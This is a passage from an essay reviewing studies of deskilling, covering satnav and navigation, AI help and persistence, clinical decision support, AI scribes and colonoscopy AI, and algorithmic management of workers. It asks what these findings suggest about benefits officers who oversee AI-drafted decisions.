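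People who had used satellite navigation for more hours over their lifetimes did slightly worse on the first trial after the change (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps afterwards (−0.22). Correlations of this size account for about 5% to 7% of the differences between people. Lifetime hours had no statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures, including how quickly people learned either maze.

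About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. A before-and-after test can detect a lasting loss. The drivers who had used satnav most since the first test had declined more in map drawing (−0.52) and on the second trial after the paths changed (−0.68).

Thirteen people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The confidence interval for the −0.68 result runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. On the first trial after the change, the correlation was 0.05. The follow-up was also unplanned. Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back, but many had moved away or couldn't be reached. All 13 had used satnav during the three years, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Dahmani and Bohbot write in the abstract that extensive use "led to" the decline, but their warning in the discussion that "spurious correlations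 are possible" is a better guide to the result.

Results from other groups are also weak, but there are more of them. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. Satnav use correlated at −0.18 with environmental knowledge (how well people could point towards places they had been or draw a map of them) and at −0.25 with people's ratings of their own sense of direction. For wayfinding, or getting to a destination, the correlation was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.41, so the pooled results don't show whether satnav helps or harms it.

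That last figure is no reassurance about unaided ability, because people used the satnav during the test in eight of the nine wayfinding experiments. The exception is an experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, in which people wore glasses displaying satnav directions for about three hours a week. After three months, their wayfinding had not changed significantly. We need studies like this to answer the question, but Miola and colleagues gave this one their worst rating for risk of bias. They judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk.

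### Do bad navigators simply use satnav more?

The results on environmental knowledge depend a lot on the type of study. All five correlational studies found that people who relied more on satnav did worse. Of the six experiments that gave some people satnav and others a different aid or none, two found that satnav users learned less, two found no difference, and two found that they did better on at least one measure, though in one of these last two, people could still use the satnav while answering. This is roughly what we would expect if part of the correlation comes from bad navigators choosing to use satnav more.

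Dahmani and Bohbot argue against the explanation that people use satnav to make up for a poor sense of direction. If that were true, they say, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction as poor. In their sample, lifetime hours of satnav use and self-rated sense of direction were almost unrelated (0.07).

The argument works only if people know how well they navigate, and these drivers apparently didn't. Their self-ratings were unrelated to performance in one maze. In the other, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but did worse once the paths changed. But someone who often gets lost can blame the road signs and buy a satnav without concluding that they are a bad navigator. People who rate themselves as poor navigators also seem to use satnav more (pooled correlation −0.25). Miola and colleagues think causation probably runs both ways, with weak navigators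 using satnav more and getting weaker as a result. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that using satnav makes them weaker.

A survey of overseers would have the same problem. If officers who relied heavily on AI summaries scored lower on empathic concern, the summaries might have dulled it, or officers who never cared much about claimants might have been more likely to read the summaries instead of the attachments.

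Yavuz, quoted in PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, found no link between satnav use and how well people in the United States, mostly young adults, found their way around new places with a map. This study also measured people only once, so it can't rule out an effect masked by some other factor.

In a more informative study, *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy* (Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant, 2026), 45 pedestrians walked two routes in an unfamiliar urban area on three days, either with a mobile map or following an experimenter. Among those with the map, heavier habitual users of navigation systems learned less about the area's overall layout, but habitual use made no detectable difference among those who followed the experimenter.

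Having the device in hand seems to set off a habit of not looking around. If years of satnav had instead worn away the ability to learn a layout, heavy users should have struggled under both conditions. An officer with a similar habit would read attentively again as soon as someone removed the summary from the screen. Results for route knowledge differed in that heavier users did worse only if they relied on a map-based strategy for finding their way. Forty-five people is a small number to divide up this way, so both patterns could easily change in a larger study.

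### Taking AI help away

Experiments with AI assistants can assign the tool at random, so the results don't depend on who chooses to use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant in a sidebar that already had the solutions and would give one if they typed "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so skipping was a fairly direct sign that someone was unwilling to try.

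The other two experiments repeated the design with fractions and then with reading comprehension. The results below are for the final problems, which nobody had help with.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
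| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. So the exclusions removed many more weak participants from the group without AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had help, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

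In the reading experiment, missed practice seems an unlikely reason for the gap, because five practice questions can't teach an adult much about reading. Loss of effort is a more likely reason, and the skipping rate did differ significantly in this experiment. An officer who has read summaries all morning may be able to understand a hospital discharge note and still not feel like opening it. But Liu and colleagues tested people right after a session of about 15 minutes. The effect could be a brief carry-over from that session, and they don't know whether it lasts for hours or days.

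How people use the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the satnav correlations, although the groups had scored about equally on the earlier test.

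Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also used fractions, but their assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Among people given this assistant and no other intervention, fewer than 40% ever requested a complete answer. This group as a whole got 62% right on the later unaided test, against 65% for people who had practised without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues reasonably suggest that the small extra effort of asking kept people working, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found.

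In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve puzzles by arranging six objects in order according to a set of clues. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could give up a few points to learn where one object went, some had to give up more, and others had no help. Once help was removed, all groups were equally accurate, but those who had been able to get help for a few points took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no help. How much people improved depended on how long they worked alone before asking for help. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for that, the number of requests made no difference.

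These puzzles were new to most people, and participants who never asked for help nearly doubled their speed at placing objects correctly during the experiment. So the people who had easy help were slower to gain a skill, rather than losing one they already had. That supports the worry about new officers who learn the job by approving drafts more than the worry about experienced ones. For experienced officers, a closer comparison is the drop in growths detected by doctors after AI became routine.

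### From finding routes to noticing people

None of these studies measured empathy or moral attention. At most, they show that people who hand over a cognitive task can get less practice at it and sometimes put in less effort afterwards. Applying this to the benefits officer requires assuming that caring about claimants declines in the same way as reading a landscape, or that a loss in one spreads to the other.

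*GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* (Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2019) links long-term satnav use to weaker "perspective-taking", which here means imagining how a place looks from another position. Working out why a claimant missed an appointment is also called perspective-taking, but treating the two as one ability because they share a name would be the jingle fallacy again.

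These studies offer little evidence on whether a decline in one ability spreads to others, and what there is isn't alarming. Dahmani and Bohbot also gave their drivers standard tests of verbal memory, visual memory and non-verbal reasoning, and the scores of the 13 who returned had not changed after three years, though a small decline could easily go undetected in a group that size. Liu and colleagues found similar effects in arithmetic and in reading, but they always tested people on the kind of task they had just had help with. They didn't check whether someone who had copied answers about fractions then gave up sooner on a passage of text, let alone on a letter from a stranger asking for help.

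A driver whose satnav fails finds out within minutes that they are lost and has a strong reason to start paying attention. Officers may never hear about their wrongful refusals, so a loss of moral attention could go uncorrected for much longer. But officers may still get moral practice outside work, whereas most people who use satnav everywhere get almost no practice at finding their way.

Researchers could easily test for transfer directly by giving half the participants AI help with fractions, taking it away, and then asking everyone to read a stranger's letter and decide how to respond. If those who had been given answers read less of the letter or missed more of what the writer needed, that would be evidence that the loss of effort extends to how people attend to others. If they gave up sooner on fractions but read the letter just as carefully, the satnav comparison would be much less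 useful.

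## Does decision support make clinicians less attentive to patients?

Medical studies are more relevant to the worry about overseers than satnav studies are, because they involve patients, whom researchers can ask how the visit went. They examine whether clinicians who work with AI lose skills, such as spotting a growth in the bowel unaided, and whether they pay less attention to the patient. These two questions are easy to confuse, but either change can happen without the other. A doctor could get worse at finding growths and still notice straight away that a patient is frightened.

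### Looking at the screen

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, for example by listing possible diagnoses. Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017), in *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, tested one such tool with 34 general practitioners (GPs) in London. Each GP first saw six patients, played by actors, with only the usual electronic records to consult. On another day, the GP saw six more with equally difficult problems, this time with the tool as well. When the GP typed in the reason for the visit, the tool listed diagnoses to consider, then reordered the list as the GP entered symptoms.

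After each consultation, the actors filled in a satisfaction questionnaire and could add comments. They commented that the doctor was looking at the computer after 6 of the 204 consultations without the tool (3%) and 30 of the 204 with it (15%). One wrote, "The technology was in the way of his communication with me." But their satisfaction scores did not differ between consultations with and without the tool, either overall or for professional care, the depth of the relationship or the length of the visit.

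These results are compatible. Actors mentioned the screen in only 24 more consultations with the tool than without it. If satisfaction had dropped by half a point on a five-point scale in each of those, the average over all 204 would have fallen by about 0.06, which a study of this size could easily miss. The actors may also have forgiven the typing because the questions were good. Sixteen of the GPs said the tool reminded them to ask important questions, and their diagnoses were more accurate with it.

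Without the tool, about three quarters of the GPs typed nothing until the end of the consultation, but with it they had to enter symptoms while the patient was still talking. Half said it altered how they ran the visit, and eight worried about losing eye contact. One said they would have asked more open questions without it. Losing those questions could matter more than losing eye contact, because a question like "How are things at home?" lets a patient bring up something the doctor had no reason to ask about, which a checklist of symptoms doesn't. So the tool may have made doctors a little less attentive to the person while making them more attentive to the disease.

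The GPs had only 20 to 30 minutes of training, and all of them used the tool on the second day, so some of the difference could come from unfamiliarity with the tool or from the order of the sessions. Porat and colleagues never tested the GPs again without the tool, so the study can't show whether any loss lasts. Looking at a patient also isn't the same as moral attention, since a doctor can do it while thinking about something else.

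Computers had this effect on consultations long before they offered diagnoses. *Digital technology in medical visits* (Marino, Alby and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of ordinary electronic records. In one, doctors spent about a quarter of the visit looking at the screen, and those who looked at it more asked fewer questions about the patient's life and responded less to emotions. In another, silences of more than ten seconds were more common when doctors used a computer than when they used pen and paper. These are mostly correlations and small observational studies, but they show why a fair test of decision support compares doctors who have it with doctors who use a computer without it, as Porat and colleagues did, rather than with doctors who have no computer.

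One remedy in Marino and colleagues' review is to turn the screen so that the patient can see it too. This may partly explain why a German trial of visual decision support had more positive results. In *Improved patient satisfaction and diagnostic accuracy in skin diseases*, Breitbart, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) recruited 31 people with skin conditions that dermatologists had already diagnosed, and had several GPs examine each of them. Sixteen GPs used a tablet app that suggested diagnoses and displayed pictures of them. A week later, another 21 GPs saw the same patients without the app, though they could search the internet. GPs with the app showed patients images in 70% of consultations, compared with 13% for the others. Most patients who saw images said they felt better supported, and the median consultation lasted ten minutes in both groups.

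Patients gave the top score to the statement "the doctor involved me in decisions as much as I wanted" after 39% of consultations with the app, compared with 23% without it. But average scores didn't differ on any of the six questions patients answered about how the doctor treated them, and the difference in top scores on this one only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). If the app had made no difference, six independent questions would still produce at least one such result about 26% of the time. The GPs who had the app were also, by chance, older and more experienced. These results suggest that patients felt at least as involved with the app as without it, but they don't show that the app made doctors more attentive.

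Funer, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Clinical Decision Support Systems on the Relationship*, asked 15 medical students, 12 trainee nurses and 18 patients in Germany what they expected from such systems. Some, especially the trainee nurses, feared that staff would "just concentrate on the screen". Others expected more conversation, because somebody would have to explain the system's results to the patient. A few patients hoped that the system would give them more say, or even act as a check on their doctors. Most participants had no experience of the systems and relied on the interviewers' descriptions, so these are predictions. They still fit fairly well with the two trials, where the screen got in the way when the doctor had to type into it but was welcome when the doctor used it to show the patient something.

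### AI scribes

Marino and colleagues also suggested that voice recognition or AI could take over the paperwork that keeps doctors typing. AI scribes now do this by listening to the consultation and drafting the visit note, which the doctor checks before it goes into the record. The doctor is therefore an overseer, at least of the note, and should have more attention free for the patient.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to use one of two AI scribes or to write notes as usual. Over two months, doctors using one of the scribes, Nabla, cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with doctors without a scribe. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, did not significantly reduce it. Doctors with either scribe generally reported less exhaustion and a lighter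 workload. They also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes.

Less exhausted doctors may well be more patient with people, but Lukac and colleagues didn't ask any patients. The UCLA team planned to fill this gap with a follow-up analysis of surveys that patients routinely complete after visits, according to *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), an entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies. Patients say whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, respected what they had to say and spent enough time with them. The entry, which the team last edited in January 2026, lists the study as completed but contains no results.

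This analysis would be valuable because the doctors didn't choose whether to have a scribe. But it could easily miss a real effect, because the plan compares everyone who had access to a scribe with everyone who didn't, and the doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits. If a scribe raised a doctor's score by three points in the visits where the doctor used it, the measured difference between the groups would be about one point.

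Until those results appear, most of the evidence from patients comes from clinics where doctors chose whether to use a scribe. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) reports how 8,120 patients at an American academic health system rated a recent visit in six areas. Patients whose doctor had used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with how much time the doctor seemed to spend with them (odds ratio 1.13). If 70% of patients were satisfied without a scribe, this would correspond to about 72.5% with one. There was no detectable difference in the other five areas.

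In their conclusion, Patel and colleagues describe the improvement as one in "perceived attention from the provider", but attention was a separate survey item, which did not change. Only one of the six items improved, with a p-value of 0.033, so chance could account for it. A survey taken at one time also can't separate the effect of the scribe from the kind of doctor who adopts one. Doctors who hate typing in front of patients might be keener to get a scribe, and might already have been better listeners.

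Two other studies used the clinics' own patient surveys. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that in a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening after visits with an AI scribe, compared with 76.6% after other visits. Patients seen with a scribe were no more likely to recommend the department. The researchers point out that staffing and crowding could also have affected the scores. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, found no change in patient satisfaction.

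Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, put observers in consulting rooms at Singapore General Hospital. Nine clinicians each ran one clinic session with an AI scribe and one without. Across 169 consultations, the clinicians looked directly at the patient 69.6% of the time without the scribe and 77.1% of the time with it, a difference of about 50 seconds in an 11-minute consultation. Eight of the nine looked at patients more with the scribe, and 27 of 39 patients in a separate survey agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

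This is the opposite of what happened to the London GPs, probably because the scribe saved clinicians from typing during the visit, while the GPs' tool made them type. But Tan and colleagues deliberately recruited experienced users, who were the most likely to benefit. The clinicians also chose which sessions to do with the scribe, and they knew someone was timing their gaze.

A Dutch study suggests that scribes help less when doctors weren't typing much before. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 GPs for two days without a scribe and two days with one, over 535 consultations. The scribe saved about 43 seconds of paperwork per consultation, but patients' ratings of the visit did not change. Almost all the GPs said they already barely typed while a patient was talking. In interviews, most patients noticed no difference, though some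 felt that they got more attention and that it was easier to get to the heart of their problem.

Interviewees also described some less obvious risks. One GP found that the summaries became less accurate when the conversation wandered, and so was less inclined to make small talk. Another said that writing the summary had been part of thinking the case through. Several people thought a recording device might discourage patients from talking about domestic violence or addiction, although most patients said it wouldn't stop them. These are the impressions of a few people, but the remark about small talk deserves follow-up. Asking about a patient's holiday may be the only way a doctor learns that her husband has left. A doctor who sticks to the topic to keep the note tidy would miss this, even while making more eye contact.

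Notes drafted with the scribe also contained about 20% fewer symptoms and more about the treatment plan. The GP has heard the patient's symptoms, but a colleague who later works from the record has not, and is in much the same position as the benefits officer reading "no good reason given".

### More time for patients or more patients?

The hopeful argument for AI assistance is that it saves time, which people then spend on each other. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a large study that allows a rough check of this argument. The study compared more than 1,800 American clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who didn't. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and 13 fewer minutes a day in the records system overall. They also saw half a patient more per week.

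A clinician who works five full days would save about 65 minutes a week in the records system. If a visit takes 30 minutes, half an extra visit a week takes only 15 of those minutes, so on average most of the saved time didn't go into extra visits. The time clinicians spent on records outside working hours wasn't significantly different, so they didn't clearly gain free time in the evenings either. Nobody measured how they used the rest of the saved time. Clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits added about one visit a week, according to TechTarget, and saved about 27 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

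The length of consultations didn't change significantly in either Singapore or the Netherlands, so if patients gained anything, it was a larger share of the doctor's attention in the same amount of time. One Dutch GP used the saved time to deal with more complaints in a single visit, which benefits the patient, while others caught up on running the practice.

These savings are small, so it may not matter much yet who gets them. Forty-three seconds isn't long enough for the benefits officer to phone a claimant, but over 40 claims it adds up to almost half an hour, enough for several calls if the agency doesn't raise the quota instead. Clinics can likewise give the saved time to patients or use it to fit in more visits. Adopters brought in an average of $167 more per month from extra visits, and a hospital that pays for the software has a reason to want more.

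### Does unaided skill decline?

Researchers have measured clinicians' skill before and after they got AI mainly in colonoscopy. A doctor slowly withdraws a camera from the bowel while looking for growths, and the software draws boxes around suspicious spots on the video. The usual measure of quality is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, the adenoma detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the months before with 648 from the months after, when the same doctors used AI for some patients but not others. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

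The study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, so a gradual loss of skill would be a rather surprising explanation. Highly practised doctors would have had to lose a fifth of their detection rate within about three months, while still doing many examinations unaided. A change in attention could happen faster. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less over the image when the software was on. Doctors who had got used to waiting for a box might have kept looking around less even when the software was off. This would resemble the pedestrians' habit of not looking around when they had a map in hand, except that the doctors' habit would have carried over to examinations without the tool.

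It is also possible that AI had little to do with the fall. The Polish study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so a change in the patients or in the work could have produced the same result. In the months after AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with it, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials, by contrast, have generally found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had become so much worse at finding adenomas that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and would also account for part of the fall in unassisted detection.

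In *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, a commentary for UCSF CODEX, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique adds that the best performers declined the most. She takes this as a warning to high performers, but some of the decline would happen by chance. Doctors who perform best in one period have usually had some luck with their patients, and tend to do less well in the next. Siddique also notes that the doctors didn't find fewer cancers, which are larger and easier to see than adenomas.

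Pedersen and colleagues ran the study that the question seems to require. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured a slightly different outcome, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
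| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Some individual doctors improved and others got worse, as might have happened without AI.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more also leaves out the smaller ones, which a less watchful doctor would presumably miss first. The less experienced doctors had gained up to two years of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

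Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations during a period when they were also using AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results would fit an effect that carries over into unassisted work but wears off once doctors stop using AI. For overseers, that would be more hopeful than a lasting loss, but it would do little for claimants if overseers use the system every day.

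Another study counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors there moved between assisted and unassisted examinations, much like the Polish doctors. Their unassisted detection didn't decline, and those who had started with high detection rates improved. But although the researchers matched the two groups of patients, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of those examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Henry and East raised this difference, and in their *Reply to Henry and East* the researchers argue that it probably reflects factors they hadn't measured. If so, the matching didn't make the groups alike, which also makes the comparison of detection rates less reliable. The researchers accept that studies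 of deskilling vary too much in period, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

Vallor's argument raises the most concern about people who learn the job with AI from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and reported better quality among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are far too few to settle the matter. The software gives trainees immediate feedback by marking a polyp they can then look at, whereas a drafted refusal letter gives a new benefits officer no such feedback.

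### Moral deskilling in medicine

When the Polish study appeared in August 2025, its co-author Marcin Romańczyk said that, to the team's knowledge, it was the first to suggest that regular AI use harms clinicians' ability at any task that matters to patients. If he was right, earlier claims that AI was eroding clinicians' moral skills were not based on any measured loss of skill in clinicians, moral or otherwise. They were based on arguments like Vallor's about nurses and care robots. Such arguments are a legitimate way to identify a risk, but they don't show that the loss has occurred.

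There was little more evidence a year later. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and identified the loss of unassisted skill as one of four possible harms. The review's evidence for this harm is the Polish study, and Sánchez concludes that we don't know how large such effects are or how long they last. The studies in the review measure things like diagnostic accuracy, detection rates and time to treatment, and a doctor could do well on all of these without noticing that a patient is too embarrassed to say what is wrong.

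The scribe studies come closer to measuring this, since some include patients' ratings of how well the doctor listened. But patients can't rate a doctor on a question that neither of them thought to raise.

In a focus group that Funer and colleagues held for people who depend on a ventilator at home, one patient described a case that a better measure would have to pick up. The researchers had told the group about an alarm system that advises nurses and relatives. A device might report that someone is getting too much air, when that person knows this and wants it that way because it makes speaking easier. The patient called this a "right to medical irrationality" and wondered whether the nurse would then follow the patient or the device.

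A nurse with technical skill would understand the alarm and know how to correct the airflow, but it takes moral attention to wonder first whether the patient has a reason. Actors like the ones in London could play patients who have such a reason but mention it only if asked. Researchers could then count how many nurses ask with and without the device's advice, and repeat the test after a year of daily use. None of the trials of decision support or scribes described above included such a test, so they don't show whether or how clinicians' moral attention changed.

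Unlike the benefits claimant, the ventilator patient can object on the spot if the nurse turns down the air without asking, and the nurse learns from the mistake. Most clinicians get this sort of correction every day because they meet the people they treat. Someone who decides from a file, such as a benefits officer or a doctor reviewing insurance claims, usually doesn't. Findings that clinicians remain attentive with AI may therefore be too optimistic for overseers who never meet the people affected.

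## Does management by algorithm make people care less about one another?

Clinicians mostly use AI to help the patient in front of them. In many other workplaces, software manages the staff. It draws up the rota, assigns tasks, tracks how fast people do them and scores the results. Researchers call this algorithmic management, though some of it uses ordinary software rather than AI. In a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 90% of American managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

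A benefits officer might use software to draft letters while the same software sets their daily target and scores their accuracy. Most of the research examines whether people managed by software become less willing to help colleagues. This is only indirect evidence about overseers, because the workers studied aren't judging anyone, and the people they might help are colleagues, not claimants. Managers who use such software to make decisions about other people are much closer to overseers, but there are fewer studies of them.

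### Less help for colleagues

In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2024) ran five preregistered studies with 3,153 participants and concluded that people become less motivated to help others when algorithms take over management tasks. The same researchers describe their work for a business audience in *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024).

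The researchers began with a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics, where management by algorithm is common. Workers with algorithmic managers were less inclined to help or support their colleagues, even after adjusting for factors such as firm size, job satisfaction, gender and income. These adjustments can't rule out every other explanation. A warehouse that runs on algorithms may also be busier, or may pay people for their individual output, and either could discourage helping.

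A field experiment avoided this problem. The researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write slogans for a German van-rental company's social media campaigns. They randomly assigned the workers to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. Afterwards, they asked the workers to advise other people on writing good slogans. Those who had worked under the algorithm offered about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. The two groups' slogans were about equally good.

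The equal slogans suggest that the algorithm didn't make people work less hard in general. But the slogans were the job and the advice was more of a favour, so a slight loss of effort would probably have shown up in the advice first. People who had just dealt with a human manager may also have imagined a person reading what they wrote, and taken more trouble over it. In that case, the algorithm would have removed an imagined reader without changing how much people cared about their peers.

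Granulo and colleagues favour a different explanation, objectification. They propose that management by algorithm leads people to see others more as objects, which makes them less keen to help. This fits fairly well with the logistics survey, where regular contact with colleagues protected workers against the effect, presumably because it is harder to see people as objects after getting to know them.

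The type of task also mattered. In another study, participants read about a workplace where a human manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. The algorithm lowered participants' motivation to help others when the manager used it to evaluate performance, but not when the manager used it to plan work and schedules. If that is right, many workplaces may avoid the effect. *Algorithmic Management* cites a representative survey in Spain and Germany that found that scheduling was the most common use. In the four European countries the OECD surveyed, 69% of firms had tools for instructing workers and only 35% had tools for evaluating them, though in the United States both figures were around 90%.

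The effect appeared even though a human manager was using the algorithm, which is the more worrying part of this result for oversight. A further study that tested human involvement directly found the same thing. Putting a person in charge is the usual answer to complaints about impersonal decisions, but here it didn't restore people's willingness to help.

An experiment with volunteers comes a little closer to measuring concern for strangers. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 Americans to write fundraising messages for a non-profit that works on food insecurity, and randomly assigned either people or an AI to evaluate the messages. Less committed volunteers put in 11% to 14% less effort when the AI was the evaluator. Perhaps an AI evaluator mainly takes away a reason to try from people who had few others. If so, it might reduce effort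 among officers who had been trying mostly to impress a supervisor, but not among those who already care a lot about claimants.

### An experiment that found no difference

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, looked for reactions to an algorithmic manager and found none. They paid 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to complete a 100-item personality test. Participants knew that either a researcher or an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. About 64% took it seriously under each kind of manager, and the two groups reported similar motivation.

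The next day, 363 of them came back for the verdict, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for about half. Serious workers who lost their bonus thought this was equally unfair whether the algorithm or the researcher had decided. Who decided also made little difference to how willing they were to do a similar task in future.

Nobody in this experiment had a chance to help anyone else, so its results don't contradict those of the slogan experiment, where people also worked equally well under both managers and differed only in how much they helped others. But it gives some reason to distrust studies that ask people to imagine an algorithmic manager. When the same researchers surveyed 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The researchers argue that people who have never had an AI manager tend to overestimate how bad it would feel, partly because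 they underestimate how well they adapt and partly because most news coverage is negative. By this argument, the slogan experiment deserves the most weight of Granulo's studies, and the difference between evaluation and scheduling deserves less because it comes from an imagined workplace.

### Lower pay without resentment

A later experiment by some of the same researchers gave people more reason to be angry. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 382 players of Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. Each player made three ten-minute attempts to produce an iron pickaxe while a manager watched. The manager then rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating earned the player nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

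There were four kinds of manager. Some were human players, and others were human players who saw an AI's recommendation first. That AI also managed some players alone, using rules about how far a player had progressed towards the pickaxe. The fourth kind was a second AI that had learned from people's ratings of recorded games.

| Manager | Rated "advanced" | Average pay per attempt | Fairness and motivation, compared with human managers |
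| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | |
| Human with AI recommendation | 31% | 26 cents | No significant difference |
| AI using rules | 1% | 18 cents | No significant difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its players felt just as fairly treated. This was partly because many of them got the rating they would have given themselves. Before they started, 61% of all players had described themselves as intermediate, and this AI rated players as intermediate 88% of the time. Players under the AI also couldn't talk to anyone else, so they had no way of finding out that the human managers were more generous.

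Players who were rated lower than they had rated themselves also reacted less strongly to the AI. Under human managers, these players found their treatment clearly less fair than did players who got the rating they expected. Under the AI using rules, this difference was roughly half as large. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues call this a muted emotional response, and suggest that people see less disrespect in a low rating from an impersonal system. This is an interpretation, because the study measured how fair players thought the ratings were, not how angry or hurt they felt.

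The muted response doesn't seem very dependable. It didn't appear in the Mechanical Turk experiment, or with the second AI, which cut pay by about 60% and left players feeling unfairly treated. HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments, with almost 700 participants, in which people felt more retaliatory when AI decided promotions and performance reviews. A lost promotion matters far more than 30 cents, so people may accept an AI's decision calmly only when little depends on it.

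Where the response does occur, it could make unfairness harder to notice, because resentment is one of the main ways unfair decisions come to light. A good player whom a human manager rates as mediocre may think "he wasn't even watching" and complain, but may accept the same rating from an AI as simply the result of the rules. In a benefits office, a claimant who thinks the system refused her might not appeal, and the officer would then hear about even fewer wrongful refusals. The claimant might also treat other people worse, since *AI-induced indifference* found that people act less prosocially after unfair treatment by an AI than by a human.

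The officer, too, might be less alarmed by an unfair refusal in a system's draft than by the same refusal from a colleague. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Bigman and others whose title states its finding, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. The Minecraft experiment doesn't test this kind of reaction, because the players were judging their own treatment, not someone else's.

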